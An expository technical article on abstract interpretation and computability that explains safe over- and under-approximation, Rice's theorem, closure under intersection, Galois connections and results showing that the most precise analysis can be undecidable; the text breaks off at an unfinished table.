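# Undecidability and the limits of exact abstraction and verification of learned systems

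## Safe approximation, decidability and Rice's theorem

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its specification. The proof must cover every possible run, including those nobody has tested, and most programs have far too many runs to examine one at a time. Two bodies of theory bear on what a verifier (a program that attempts such proofs) can achieve. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a theory of reasoning about all runs at once through approximate descriptions. Computability theory, which dates from the 1930s, identifies undecidable questions, which no algorithm can answer in every case. Both theories matter to a current dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers want formal guarantees for advanced AI systems before deployment, and others object that undecidability makes such guarantees impossible,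 sometimes citing versions of the classical theorems rewritten for AI. Whether the objection holds depends on exactly what the theorems cover.

### Properties as sets, and descriptions that cover them

In abstract interpretation, a property is the set of all things that have it. *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2019) identifies "to be an even integer" with the set of even integers, and 42 has the property because it belongs to that set. One property implies another when its set is contained in the other's, as being greater than 42 implies being positive. The contained set is the stronger, more precise property. A program property is a set of states (the values of all variables at some moment) or of whole runs. A program's concrete property is the set of states or runs that can actually occur.

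An analyser can seldom handle that set directly. Instead, it picks a description from a limited collection, called its abstract domain, which might consist of the signs of numbers or of intervals such as "between 0 and 10". The description it picks includes every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones, and is called a sound over-approximation, or safe approximation. Cousot's example is the set of odd natural numbers. The signs "positive", "zero or positive" and "any integer" all cover this set, and "positive" is the tightest. In some other domains, a set may have no tightest description.

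Such a loose description can still support a proof. Suppose a verifier has to show that a program never reaches a bad state. Let R be the set of states the program can reach and D a description with R ⊆ D. If D contains no bad state, neither does R, and the proof is complete even though the analyser never computed R. If D does contain a bad state, the program may be able to reach it, or it may be an unreachable state introduced by the approximation, in which case the warning is a false alarm. A sound analyser may therefore warn about faults that do not exist, but it cannot miss one that does. Testing observes only a subset of the program's real runs, so every failure it finds is genuine, but others may remain undetected.

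### The rule of signs

The standard small example of safe approximation is sign analysis. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta, born around 598, gave rules for the sign of a sum or a product, and an analyser can apply them without the numbers' values.

| First number | Second number | Sign of product | Sign of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | positive |
| positive | negative | negative | unknown |
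| negative | negative | positive | negative |
| positive | zero | zero | positive |
| negative | zero | zero | negative |

The signs of two numbers determine the sign of their product, so the abstract operation for multiplication loses no information about sign. They don't always determine the sign of a sum, since 5 + (−3) is positive and 3 + (−5) is negative. The only sound entry for adding a positive and a negative number is therefore "unknown", which stands for the set of all integers and so is correct but gives no information about the result.

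An "unknown" result is harmless if the tool that uses it has a safe fallback. Cousot gives the example of a compiler that removes unnecessary checks that an array index is not negative. If the analysis shows that the index is zero or positive, the compiler can remove the check. If the sign is unknown, the compiler keeps the check, and the program runs slightly slower but no less safely.

The same rules extend to loops, where the number of runs is unlimited. A program might set x to 0 and then add 1 to x any number of times. x is zero when the loop starts, and if x is zero or positive before a pass, adding 1, a positive number, gives a positive result. By induction, x is never negative, however long the loop runs. An analyser can reach this conclusion in a couple of steps, while testing could confirm it only up to some number of passes.

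False alarms arise just as easily. Let x be positive and consider the expression 1/(x − x + 1), whose denominator is always 1. An analyser that tracks only signs treats x − x as a positive number minus a positive number, so the result is "unknown". Adding 1 still gives "unknown", and the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. The precision is lost because the analyser does not record that both occurrences of x stand for the same number. A richer domain avoids many losses of precision. With intervals, a number between 7 and 10 plus a number between −3 and −1 lies between 4 and 9, so the sum is certainly positive, which signs alone could not establish. Intervals would not help with x − x, however, because they also ignore the link between the two occurrences.

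Soundness is easy to lose by accident. An early sign analysis by Michel Sintzoff, which Cousot reproduces, had only two signs. It counted 0 as "pos" but kept the rule that "pos" times "neg" is "neg". Since 0 × (−1) is 0, which counts as "pos", the rule leaves out a value that occurs, and the correct entry is "unknown". Cousot's paper also shows that the sign rules for subtraction hold for mathematical integers but fail for machine integers, which can overflow. For example, Java's method for absolute values returns a wrong result for the smallest integer the language can represent. A soundness proof connects an analysis to a mathematical model of the program, so it no longer covers what the computer does if the computer departs from that model.

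In *Automatic Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot (2003) observes that an analyser whose domain has no description for some property might loop forever, run out of resources or need human help. He requires instead that it always return something in finite time, so every domain must contain a description that covers everything, meaning "I don't know". No amount of engineering can eliminate this answer, for reasons that come from computability theory.

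### Decidable and confirmable sets

A set is decidable if one algorithm, given any candidate, always halts and correctly answers whether the candidate belongs. The even numbers and the primes are both decidable sets. A set meets a weaker condition, and is called confirmable, if an algorithm eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, but may run forever on non-members. The technical term is computably enumerable, because an algorithm can list the set's members one after another.

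A theorem that Emil Post published in 1944 states that a set is decidable exactly when both it and its complement are confirmable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* proves it in a few lines. If a set is decidable, then both are clearly confirmable. Conversely, if both are confirmable, we can decide whether a candidate belongs to the set by alternating steps of the two confirming algorithms. The candidate belongs to either the set or its complement, so one algorithm must eventually accept, and whichever does gives the answer.

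The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The proof uses the fact that a program's text is data that another program can read. Suppose some procedure H always halts and correctly determines whether a program p halts on an input x. Then we can write a program q that takes any program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text as input. The program q loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When q runs on its own text, it therefore halts if and only if H outputs no. But since H is always correct, it outputs no if and only if q does not halt on its own text. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

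Textbooks usually credit Alan Turing's 1936 paper with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor the word "halt" in that paper. Turing's machines were meant to run forever and print the digits of a number, and he proved that no procedure can determine whether a machine will print digits forever, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene stated and proved the halting result in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the question of whether a machine will ever print a given symbol translates easily into the question of whether it halts.

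Halting is undecidable, but if a program halts, running it will eventually confirm this. By Post's theorem, halting would be decidable if non-halting could also be confirmed whenever it occurs, so no algorithm can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever. The same asymmetry applies to safety claims. If a program crashes on some input, a systematic search through all inputs and running times will eventually find the crash. But no procedure can confirm the absence of crashes for every program that never crashes. If one existed, it could confirm that a program runs forever on a given input: one would add a deliberate crash after the end of that run and check that the modified program never crashes.

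### Rice's theorem and its proof

Henry Gordon Rice showed that the undecidability of halting is typical of questions about what programs compute. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, so two programs with the same input-output behaviour either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia joins these two conditions with "or", which must be a slip, since the proof needs both.) A programming language is universal if it can express every computation that a Turing machine can perform. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property for all programs of a universal language.

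The proof turns any decider for such a property into a decider for halting. Call the property P, and let *loop* be a program that never halts on any input. Assume that *loop* lacks P; if it has P, run the same argument on the property "not P", which is decidable exactly when P is. Since P is non-trivial, some program A has it. Now take any program M and input x for which the halting question is open, and write a new program B that does the following on an input y:

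1. Run M on x and throw away the result.
2. Run A on y and return its output.

If M halts on x, B gets past the first step on every input and computes exactly what A computes. P is semantic and A has P, so B has P. If M does not halt on x, B never gets past the first step and computes nothing on any input, so it behaves exactly like *loop* and lacks P. An algorithm that decided P could therefore decide whether M halts on x, because B can be written mechanically and the algorithm applied to its text without running B. Since halting is undecidable, so is P.

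For example, let P be "returns 0 on every input" and let A be the one-line program that does so. Then B returns 0 on every input if M halts on x and returns nothing otherwise. The same construction works for "correctly adds two numbers" and "always returns an output", which the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions as examples of practical interest.

### What the theorem leaves open

Each condition in the statement of Rice's theorem is necessary. The theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend on what a program computes. The number of minus signs in a program is a property of its text, and it can be decided by counting. But a property that falls outside Rice's theorem may be undecidable for some other reason. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2025), in *The Best of Abstract Interpretations*, study whether an analysis reaches the most precise result that its abstract domain allows. This depends on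 how the program is written. If a program adds 1 to a positive x and then subtracts 1, sign analysis returns "positive" after the addition but only "zero or positive" after the subtraction. For a program that leaves x unchanged, it returns "positive", although the two programs compute the same thing. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to this property, and Giacobazzi and Ranzato needed a separate argument to prove it undecidable.

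The condition on the language matters because the proof constructs a program B that must be able to run an arbitrary M. In a language too weak for that, the construction fails. Programs with finitely many possible states are a clear case, since a verifier can in principle visit every state. But not every restriction makes such questions decidable. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated his result for the set of values a program produces over all its inputs. He showed that the same limit holds when every program is certain to halt, even when every program is primitive recursive, a much narrower class in which each loop has a bound fixed before it starts. For example, a program can take a number n, simulate M on x for n steps, and return 7 if M has halted by then and 0 if not. This program halts on every n, but deciding whether it ever returns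 7 would require deciding whether M halts on x.

Rice's theorem concerns a single algorithm for all programs, so it does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Rice himself wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For one program and one yes-or-no question, a correct algorithm always exists, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, but it may be difficult to find out which. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that prints a digit each time it finds another pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). Whether it prints infinitely many digits is an open problem in number theory, which a mathematician may one day solve without contradicting Rice's theorem.

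This exemption is limited because one program can have infinitely many inputs, and its behaviour on each is a separate question. Davis defined the halting problem separately for each machine, as the task of deciding from which starting situations that machine eventually stops. If the machine is universal, meaning that it can run any program given to it as data, this task is as hard as the general halting problem. So even for a single, fully known system, there may be no algorithm that predicts its behaviour on every input.

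### What a verifier of arbitrary programs must give up

No verifier for a non-trivial semantic property can accept every program in a universal language, always halt, never give a wrong answer and never answer "unknown". Such a verifier would decide the property, which Rice's theorem rules out. Oh (2026), in lecture slides for a university course, presents a closely related trade-off among capturing all of a program's behaviours, capturing only its behaviours, and doing so without human help.

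Designers can choose which property to give up. A bug-finding tool that may miss faults gives up correctness if its users treat a lack of warnings as approval. A tool that searches for a proof until it finds one gives up termination, and its users cannot tell whether a long search will ever end. Sound static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it, usually gives up definite answers. It halts and its approvals are reliable, but for some programs it returns "unknown" or an alarm that may be false.

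By itself this choice guarantees very little, since a tool that returned "unknown" for every program would also be sound and would also halt. An analyser's value depends on how often it gives a definite answer, which Rice's theorem does not determine. The theorem does imply that every sound verifier that always halts returns "unknown" on infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers for them would produce a verifier that decides the property. A more precise abstract domain or a handwritten proof may still resolve any one of these programs.

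## Order theory: when a most precise safe approximation exists

Looser descriptions cause more false alarms, so the ideal description of a set is its best abstraction, which covers the set and lies inside every other description in the abstract domain that covers it. Whether a best abstraction exists depends only on which sets the domain can describe and which of those sets contain which others. This is a question of order theory, the mathematics of such comparisons, and undecidability has no bearing on it.

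### A disk has no best polygon

A common way to describe the values of two program variables is to draw a convex polygon around them, which a computer can store as a finite list of linear inequalities. With three or more variables, the shape is a polyhedron. If the variables take only finitely many pairs of values, the best polygon is their convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. But Cousot and Cousot point out in *Abstract Interpretation Frameworks* (1992) that a sphere has no best polyhedron. Cousot uses a construction by Archimedes to illustrate that a disk likewise has no best polygon.

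No polygon is the smallest one that covers a disk of radius 1. A corner of a covering polygon cannot touch the disk, because the disk's edge is smooth and the two sides meeting at the corner would cut into it. Each corner therefore lies outside the disk, and we can cut it off along a line that just touches the disk. The remaining polygon is strictly smaller and still covers the disk.

Slicing the corners off a square of side 2 gives a regular octagon, and repeating the process gives 16 sides, then 32. The areas are 4, 3.314, 3.183 and 3.152, approaching the disk's area of π, or about 3.142, without reaching it. A best polygon would have to lie inside all of these polygons. The only region that does so and still covers the disk is the disk itself, which is not a polygon.

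A safety proof can exist even when there is no best polygon. If the bad states stay some fixed distance away from the disk, however small, a polygon with enough sides can enclose the disk without touching them, which proves that the program never reaches them. If every point outside the disk is bad, no polygon can prove safety, although the program is safe. The same limit applies to a neural network whose possible outputs fill a curved region.

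Restricting the number of sides still does not guarantee a most precise polygon. No smaller polygon with at most four sides fits inside the square of side 2 and covers the disk. But the same square turned by 45 degrees covers the disk equally well, and neither square lies inside the other.

### Minimal descriptions without a best one

The two squares are minimal because each covers the disk and no other description in the domain fits between it and the disk. A best abstraction is always minimal, but a minimal abstraction is the best only if it also lies inside every other safe one.

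Sign analysis can fail in this way too. Cousot considers a domain in which "positive" and "negative" both include zero, and zero has no description of its own. Neither sign is a more precise description of 0 than the other, and which one is more useful depends on what the program does next. In 3 + 0, treating 0 as positive makes the sum positive, while treating it as negative makes the sum "unknown". In −3 + 0, it is the other way round. An analyser could try both signs each time, but ten such choices give 1,024 combinations.

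Cousot and Cousot describe a less artificial case from logic programming, where an analyser shortens long expressions by replacing everything below a certain depth with new variables, which can stand for anything. The expression p(g(f(u), f(f(v))), f(f(v))) contains f(f(v)) twice. Cutting it at depth three can give p(g(f(u), f(x)), f(f(y))), which keeps the double f at the end but no longer shows that the two occurrences match. It can also give p(g(f(u), f(z)), f(z)), which keeps the match but loses the double f. Both results cover the original expression, but neither covers the other, so neither is the most precise. Kim Marriott and Harald Søndergaard restored a best answer by allowing each variable to occur only once, which means such matches are never recorded.

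### Closure under intersection

These failures have the same cause. A set P has a best abstraction exactly when the domain contains I, the intersection of all the sets in the domain that cover P. If the domain contains I, then I is the best abstraction, because it covers P and lies inside every other set that does. Conversely, if P has a best abstraction Q, then Q lies inside every covering set, and so inside I. Q is also one of the covering sets, so I lies inside Q. The two are therefore equal, and the domain contains I.

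It follows that every set has a best abstraction exactly when the domain is closed under intersection, meaning that the intersection of any collection of its sets also belongs to it. If the domain is closed, it contains I for every P. Conversely, suppose every set has a best abstraction, and let P be the intersection of some collection of sets from the domain. Each set in the collection covers P, so the best abstraction of P lies inside all of them and hence inside P. It also covers P, so it equals P, and P belongs to the domain.

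Mathematicians call such a collection a Moore family. By convention, the intersection of no sets at all is the set of everything, so a Moore family always contains the description "unknown".

| Domain | Closed under intersection? |
|---|---|
| Intervals of integers, with the empty set | Yes |
| "Zero or positive", "zero or negative", "unknown" | No: the two signs intersect in {0} |
| Convex polygons with at most four sides | No: the two squares intersect in an octagon |
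| All convex polygons | No: infinitely many can intersect in a disk |

Any two polygons intersect in a polygon, a segment, a point or nothing, so in the last row only infinite collections can have an intersection that is not itself a description. Checking pairs of descriptions is therefore not enough.

A designer can always repair a domain by adding the missing intersections. For the signs, it is enough to add {0}. For polygons, the repair adds every closed convex region, and there are too many of these for each to have a finite description. The designer can instead remove descriptions. If only rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides remain, every bounded set of points has a best one. For the disk, this is the square of side 2, which includes the point (0.9, 0.9) that the octagon excludes. So a domain in which every set has a best abstraction may be less precise than one in which some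 sets have none. For example, a domain that contains only "unknown" has a best abstraction for every set but gives no information about any of them.

### Galois connections

An analyser manipulates descriptions, such as the pair of numbers 0 and 5, and not the sets they stand for. The theory therefore uses two functions. The function γ (gamma) takes a description to the set it means, and α (alpha) takes a set to a description. Write a ⊑ b if the description a is at least as precise as b. The two functions form a Galois connection if, for every set c and every description a,

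α(c) ⊑ a if and only if c ⊆ γ(a).

The right-hand side means that a is a sound description of c, and the left-hand side means that α(c) is at least as precise as a. Their equivalence makes α(c) the best abstraction of c. Setting a equal to α(c) makes the left-hand side true, so c ⊆ γ(α(c)) and α(c) is sound. α(c) is also at least as precise as any other sound description of c.

Conversely, if every set has a best abstraction, then the function α that maps each set to its best abstraction forms a Galois connection with γ. If a covers c, then α(c) ⊑ a because α(c) is the best abstraction of c. If α(c) ⊑ a, then γ(a) contains γ(α(c)), which contains c. Having a best abstraction for every set, closure under intersection and having a Galois connection are therefore equivalent. Polyhedra have a well-defined γ, since every list of inequalities describes a definite set, but no α forms a Galois connection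 with it.

*Approximations* (Miné, 2013) gives the example of the set {0, 1, 2, 5}. The most precise interval containing it is [0, 5], which represents {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Converting a set to its description and back may add elements, here 3 and 4, but never removes any. Repeating the conversion adds nothing more, because the domain can describe the enlarged set exactly.

### The best version of an operation

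A program changes its variables, so an analyser also needs abstract versions of operations. Let f be a real operation on sets of values, such as doubling every value. An abstract operation g is sound if its result always covers everything that f can produce:

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(g(a)) for every description a.

The candidate for the best choice is α∘f∘γ, read from right to left. It takes the set that a description stands for, applies the real operation to every member, and returns the best description of the result. The proof that no sound operation is more precise takes one step. By the definition of a Galois connection, with f(γ(a)) in place of c, the soundness condition is equivalent to

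α(f(γ(a))) ⊑ g(a) for every description a.

So g is sound exactly when, on every input, its result is either the same as that of α∘f∘γ or less precise. This makes α∘f∘γ the most precise sound operation, called the best correct approximation of f.

Giacobazzi and Ranzato recall an example that the Cousots posed in 1979 as a challenge to automatic program synthesis. The task is to find the best interval version of a test that lets a program continue only if x ≤ y. Suppose x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d]. Values that pass the test must satisfy x ≤ d and y ≥ a, so if any values pass, the best result is [a, min(b, d)] for x and [max(a, c), d] for y. With x in [0, 10] and y in [−2, 5], both intervals shrink to [0, 5]. Leaving the intervals unchanged would also be sound, but less precise.

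Here, a short calculation finds the best operation. In general, the definition α∘f∘γ proves only that a best operation exists, since γ(a) may be infinite and there may be no algorithm that computes the result.

### Exact and complete operations

The best correct approximation can still lose information. In Miné's example, doubling the integers in [0, 1] produces {0, 2}, but the smallest interval containing that set is [0, 2], which also includes 1. An operation g is exact if γ(g(a)) = f(γ(a)) for every description a, so that it never adds extra values like this. Adding 1 to an interval is exact because shifting a run of consecutive integers by 1 produces another run of consecutive integers.

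An abstract operation g is complete for an operation f on sets if applying g to a set's description gives the same result as applying f to the set itself and then abstracting, that is, if α(f(c)) = g(α(c)) for every set c. Doubling is complete for intervals because the smallest and largest members of a set determine the smallest and largest members after doubling, so losing the information about what lay between them does not affect the resulting interval. Four operations on integers show that exactness and completeness are independent.

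| Operation | Exact for intervals? | Complete for intervals? |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Double | No: [0, 1] yields {0, 2} | Yes |
| Keep only values up to 1 | Yes | No: {0, 2} yields {0}, but [0, 2] yields [0, 1] |
| Square | No: [0, 2] yields {0, 1, 4} | No: {−2, 2} yields {4}, but [−2, 2] yields [0, 4] |

All four have a best correct approximation, including squaring, which is neither exact nor complete. Giacobazzi and Ranzato note that, conversely, an abstract operation that is exact or complete must be the best correct approximation.

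### Best steps may not give a best result

An analyser usually handles a program one instruction at a time, using each result as the input to the next step. If every step is sound, so is the whole analysis. But the whole analysis may not be as precise as soundness allows, even if every step is.

Giacobazzi and Ranzato demonstrate this with two small programs. The first leaves even numbers unchanged and adds 1 to odd numbers. The second returns 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers. Running the first and then the second always returns 0, because the first always outputs an even number. If the input is 0 or 1, the analyser starts with [0, 1].

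1. The real results of the first program are 0 and 2. The best interval is [0, 2], which adds the value 1.
2. Applied to 0, 1 and 2, the second program returns 0, 1 and 0. The best interval is [0, 1].

The best description of the combined program's result is [0, 0]. The analyser returns [0, 1] because it has to allow for an odd number that never occurs. If the safety requirement were that the result is never 1, the analyser would raise a false alarm, and no interval version of either step, however precise, could remove it.

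Combining two best steps is certain to give the best result if the first step is exact or the second is complete. An exact first step passes on no impossible values, and a complete second step gives the same answer whether or not it receives them. In a similar example by Miné, a program doubles an integer and then keeps only results up to 1. Starting from [0, 1], doubling can produce only 0 and 2, and only 0 passes the test, but the analyser obtains [0, 2] and then [0, 1]. It loses precision because doubling is not exact and the test is not complete. If the program performs the test before the doubling, the combined analysis is the best for every interval.

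Branches cause no loss of this kind, because combining the best results for the two sides gives the best result for the whole. Loops can lose precision, because the analyser starts each pass from the rounded result of the last. Giacobazzi and Ranzato construct an example with four properties, numbered 0 to 3 from strongest to weakest, and a domain that lacks property 1. One pass of the loop turns 0 into 1, leaves 1 unchanged and turns 2 into 3. Starting from 0, the real loop settles at 1, and the domain's best description of 1 is 2. But the analyser rounds 1 up to 2 after the first pass, so the second pass takes it to 3.

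An analysis can sometimes recover precision it has lost. If a program adds 1 to a positive number and then subtracts 1, sign analysis gives "zero or positive", as described earlier. If the program then adds 1 again, the analysis gives "positive", which is the best description of the final result. So an analysis can be as precise as possible overall even when part of it is not.

Switching domains does not, in general, remove the problem. Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove that every domain, except those that record everything or nothing, has some program for which the step-by-step analysis is not the best. They also show that there may be no smallest set of descriptions that would make the analysis of a given program the best if added to the domain. However, earlier work by Giacobazzi and colleagues identified conditions under which a smallest refinement that achieves completeness does exist.

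### Analysis without best abstractions

Polyhedra lack best abstractions, but designers would not want to abandon such a useful domain. Cousot and Cousot (1992) relax the theory to allow domains like this. The most direct way is to keep γ, which gives every description a definite meaning, and drop the requirement for a best α. A description a is then sound for a set c if c ⊆ γ(a), and the analyser may use any sound description it finds.

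The soundness proof for a whole program still works, because it does not require the tightest description. If the analyser's starting description covers the program's starting states, and every step preserves this coverage, then the final description covers everything the program can reach. For a loop, it is enough to find a description that covers the starting states and every state that one pass can reach from a state it covers. The earlier loop example used the same induction to prove that x is never negative.

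The analyser's choices can be built into its abstract operations in advance or made during the analysis by a rule called a widening. A widening takes the previous description and the new one and returns a description that covers both. It must also ensure that the sequence of descriptions stops changing after finitely many steps. For example, a loop might start with x = 0 and add 1 while x is less than 10. The interval for x at the start of each pass grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on. A simple widening replaces a bound that keeps moving with infinity, which almost at once gives [0, ∞], a sound but loose interval. Applying the loop's test and addition once more tightens this to [0, 10], which is also sound. Cousot and Cousot call an operator that controls this kind of tightening a narrowing.

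No best widening exists, as Giacobazzi and Ranzato observe when they exclude widenings from their study of best analyses. One valid widening returns "unknown" as soon as anything changes. The theory guarantees that this widening is sound, just as it does for a carefully designed one, so the precision of the result depends on the designer's judgement.

Without best abstractions, an analyser can also return a less precise result for a smaller set of possible values. With a Galois connection, the description of a subset is always at least as precise as the description of the full set. Cousot and Cousot prove that this can fail when an analyser chooses among minimal descriptions. In the sign domain without a separate zero, for example, it might describe {0} as "negative", while {0, 5} can only be "positive". Adding 3 then gives "positive" for {0, 5} but "unknown" for {0}.

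Cousot and Cousot recommend using the strongest framework that suits the application, because it gives the designer more guidance. A Galois connection lets the designer calculate the abstract operations from the real ones, whereas a weaker framework may require guessing them and then proving them sound.

### Descriptions from below

A tool for finding bugs may need an under-approximation, a description that includes only behaviours the program can show. Like testing, it may miss faults but causes no false alarms. Under-approximation is the dual of over-approximation, so the best under-approximation of a set is the largest description that fits inside it. Every set has one exactly when the domain is closed under union.

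*Limits and Difficulties in the Design of Under-Approximation Abstract Domains* (Ascari, Bruni and Gori, 2024) argues that the symmetry between over- and under-approximation is misleading in practice. After a program sets x to 0, the set of possible values is {0}. Many sets contain {0}, but its only subsets are {0} and the empty set. The empty set is a sound under-approximation of anything and carries no information, like "unknown" in over-approximation, but it is much harder to recover from. An over-approximating analyser that has lost the value of x regains it when the program next sets x to a constant. An under-approximating analyser that has reached the empty set has no state to apply the assignment to, so the result stays empty at least until that path joins another.

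The domain could include a separate description for each number, but closure under union would then require it to contain every combination of those descriptions. Describing k numbers separately requires at least 2^k members, and describing infinitely many requires more members than there are integers. Ascari and colleagues exclude domains of that size as impractical.

They then prove that for every remaining domain that can describe at least one single integer, some addition loses all information unnecessarily. Suppose the domain contains {0}. By the size limit, it can contain {0, m} for only finitely many numbers m, so there is a non-zero m for which it does not. The best under-approximation of {0, m} is then {0}. Subtracting m from {0, m} gives {−m, 0}, which has the non-empty description {0}. But the analyser subtracts m from {0} and obtains {−m}, which it must replace with the empty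 set unless the domain contains {−m}. If it does, subtracting 2m from the original set gives {−2m, −m}, which also has a non-empty description, but the analyser obtains {−2m}, which it must replace with the empty set unless the domain contains that too. To avoid the empty set every time, the domain would need a separate description for every multiple of −m, which the size limit rules out.

A short program shows the effect. Its author meant to exclude all values of x up to 0 but excluded only 0 itself. A loop then divides 7 by x and adds 1 to x on each pass while x is below 10, so if x starts at −1, the second pass divides by zero. Ascari and colleagues analyse the program with intervals that must contain 0 or 1, a domain that is closed under union. Starting with x between −1 and 10, the test removes 0, and the largest permitted interval inside the remaining set is [1, 10], which omits the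 value −1 that leads to the fault. After one addition, every tracked value is at least 2, so no permitted interval fits, the description becomes empty, and the analyser reports no error.

The result also holds for machine integers between −N and N if N is large enough and the domain's size grows no faster than some power of N. Other versions cover multiplication of floating-point numbers with unbounded exponents.

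The theorems of Ascari and colleagues show that, for each domain, at least one operation in the family causes the loss. A program that avoids that operation may be unaffected, so the theorems do not prove that most programs get trivial answers, though Ascari and colleagues expect this. A small, fixed set of operations may cause no loss. For example, a domain made up of the empty set, {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 2} and {0, 1, 2} never loses information in this way if the program only subtracts 1 or 2. The theorems also assume a fixed domain with best under-approximations. They do not apply to incorrectness logic, Peter O'Hearn's system for proving that a program has a bug, because its proofs can use any formula that describes reachable states.

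## Computability theory: whether the most precise approximation can be found

A Galois connection guarantees that every set of values has a best abstraction. An analyser, however, is given the text of a program rather than the set of values the program can produce. It can still compute the best abstraction for many programs, but no algorithm can do so for all programs, even if the abstract domain has only a few elements.

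### A best description that no algorithm can find

Take any machine M and any input w, and write a program that does the following:

1. Simulate M on w in some working variables, and clear them if M halts.
2. Set x to 1.

Suppose the abstract domain has three descriptions for the final value of x: "no value", "positive" and "unknown". This domain is closed under intersection, so every set has a best abstraction in it. If M halts on w, the program ends with x = 1, and the best description is "positive". If M runs forever, so does the program, which means the set of final values is empty and the best description is "no value". An algorithm that found the best description for every program of this form would therefore decide the halting problem.

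The domain's small size does not help, because the difficulty is in finding the set rather than describing it. An analyser can always soundly return "positive", which covers both cases but is less precise than it could be when M runs forever. If M halts, running the program will eventually confirm that "positive" is the best description, but no procedure can confirm "no value" in every case where it is the best.

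Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Elusive but Coverable*. They represent a set by a program that confirms its members, and show that no single algorithm can determine, for every such program and every value v, whether the set's best abstraction includes v. The only exception is the domain whose sole description is "unknown". In any other domain, the best abstraction of some set excludes some value v. Whether the best abstraction of a program's set excludes this v depends only on the set, so it is a semantic property of the program. A program that accepts nothing has this property and a program that accepts only v lacks it, so the property is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

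Each best abstraction may still be simple. To check whether v lies in a given interval, we only have to compare it with two bounds. But no algorithm can find those bounds from the program in every case.

For intervals, an algorithm can at least approach the best bounds from inside by running the program for longer and longer and recording the smallest and largest values so far. Everything between them belongs to the best interval, and every member of the best interval eventually falls between them. Carpenter and Giacobazzi link this procedure to dynamic analysis, which draws conclusions from a program's runs. Their example is Daikon, a tool that observes executions and proposes properties that probably always hold. The recorded interval may stop growing, but in general no algorithm can determine when it has. A safety proof needs a description that certainly covers every possible value, so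 a sound static analyser has to approach the best interval from outside.

### Whether an analysis has reached the best result

Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether an analyser has found the best description. They consider an analyser that handles a program one instruction at a time, without widening, using the best correct approximation of each instruction (which solver-based methods can sometimes construct automatically). They assume the analyser halts on every program, as it does with a finite domain such as signs.

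A sign analyser run on the program that simulates M returns either "no value" or "positive" for x. If it returns "no value", then M does not halt, because the analysis is sound. If it returns "positive", that result is the best one exactly when M halts. So an algorithm that could recognise best results would, together with the analyser, decide the halting problem.

The proof by Giacobazzi and Ranzato covers every domain of decidable sets except the one that contains only "unknown". It relies on a theorem by Kleene: for any computable method h of turning programs into programs, there is a program e that computes the same thing as h(e). This makes it possible to construct a program that contradicts any claimed test of its own analysis. Suppose such a test exists, and fix a starting description a that covers at least one value. Define h(p) as follows:

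- If the analysis of p from a is the best and returns something other than a, let h(p) be a program whose results have a as their best description.
- If the analysis is the best and returns a, let h(p) be a program whose results have a different best description.
- If the analysis is not the best, let h(p) be a program that produces exactly the values covered by the analyser's result for p.

Some program e computes the same thing as h(e). In the first case, the analysis of e is supposed to be the best and returns something other than a, but the best description of e's results is a. In the second case, the analysis is supposed to be the best and returns a, but the best description is not a. In the third case, the analysis is supposed not to be the best, but e produces every value that the returned description covers, so it is the best. Every case is contradictory, so the test cannot exist.

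Rice's theorem does not apply here, because two programs can compute the same thing while only one of them has a best analysis. Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that such pairs are easy to produce. Suppose an interval analysis of a program starts from [0, 10] and returns a result that leaves out some number b. A modified program first tests whether x is 0 or 10 and, if it is, then tests whether x is neither 0 nor 10. If x passes both tests, the modified program replaces it with b. Otherwise, it runs the original program.

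No value can pass both tests, so the two programs behave identically. But the analyser describes the values that pass the first test as [0, 10]. This interval includes values that pass the second test, such as 5, so the analyser adds b to the possible results. The same construction works in other domains that contain a suitable inexact description. So any analysis of this kind that ever returns something more informative than "unknown" when it starts from "unknown" gives different results for some programs that compute the same thing. An edit that doesn't change a program's behaviour can therefore introduce or remove a false alarm.

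### Rewriting the program or changing the domain

The result depends on how a program is written, but Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove that no compiler can rewrite every program into an equivalent one with a best analysis. This holds even if the two programs need to agree only on the inputs covered by one starting description a.

Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a chosen description b, other than "unknown", is the best description of a program's results from a, because this is a non-trivial semantic property. With the compiler, however, we could decide it by compiling the program, analysing the compiled version and comparing the result with b, because the compiled version has the same results as the original and its analysis gives the best description of them.

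The theorem allows every program to have a suitable rewriting. If b is the best description of a program's results and the language can test for membership in b, we can add a final test that lets the program finish only if its result lies in b. Every real result passes, so the program's behaviour does not change, and the analyser's result becomes b. For example, if x is positive and a program adds 1 and then subtracts 1, testing whether x > 0 at the end restores the answer "positive". A compiler cannot add the right test to every program because it would have to compute b first.

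Another possible remedy is to add descriptions to the domain without changing the program. As the section on order theory mentioned, there may be no smallest addition that works. Giacobazzi and Ranzato show this with a program that sets z to 2, adds 1 and subtracts 1. The table shows the result after each instruction for sign analysis and for two larger domains.

| Instruction | Signs | Signs, "above 1" and "above 2" | Signs, {2} and {3} |
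|---|---|---|---|
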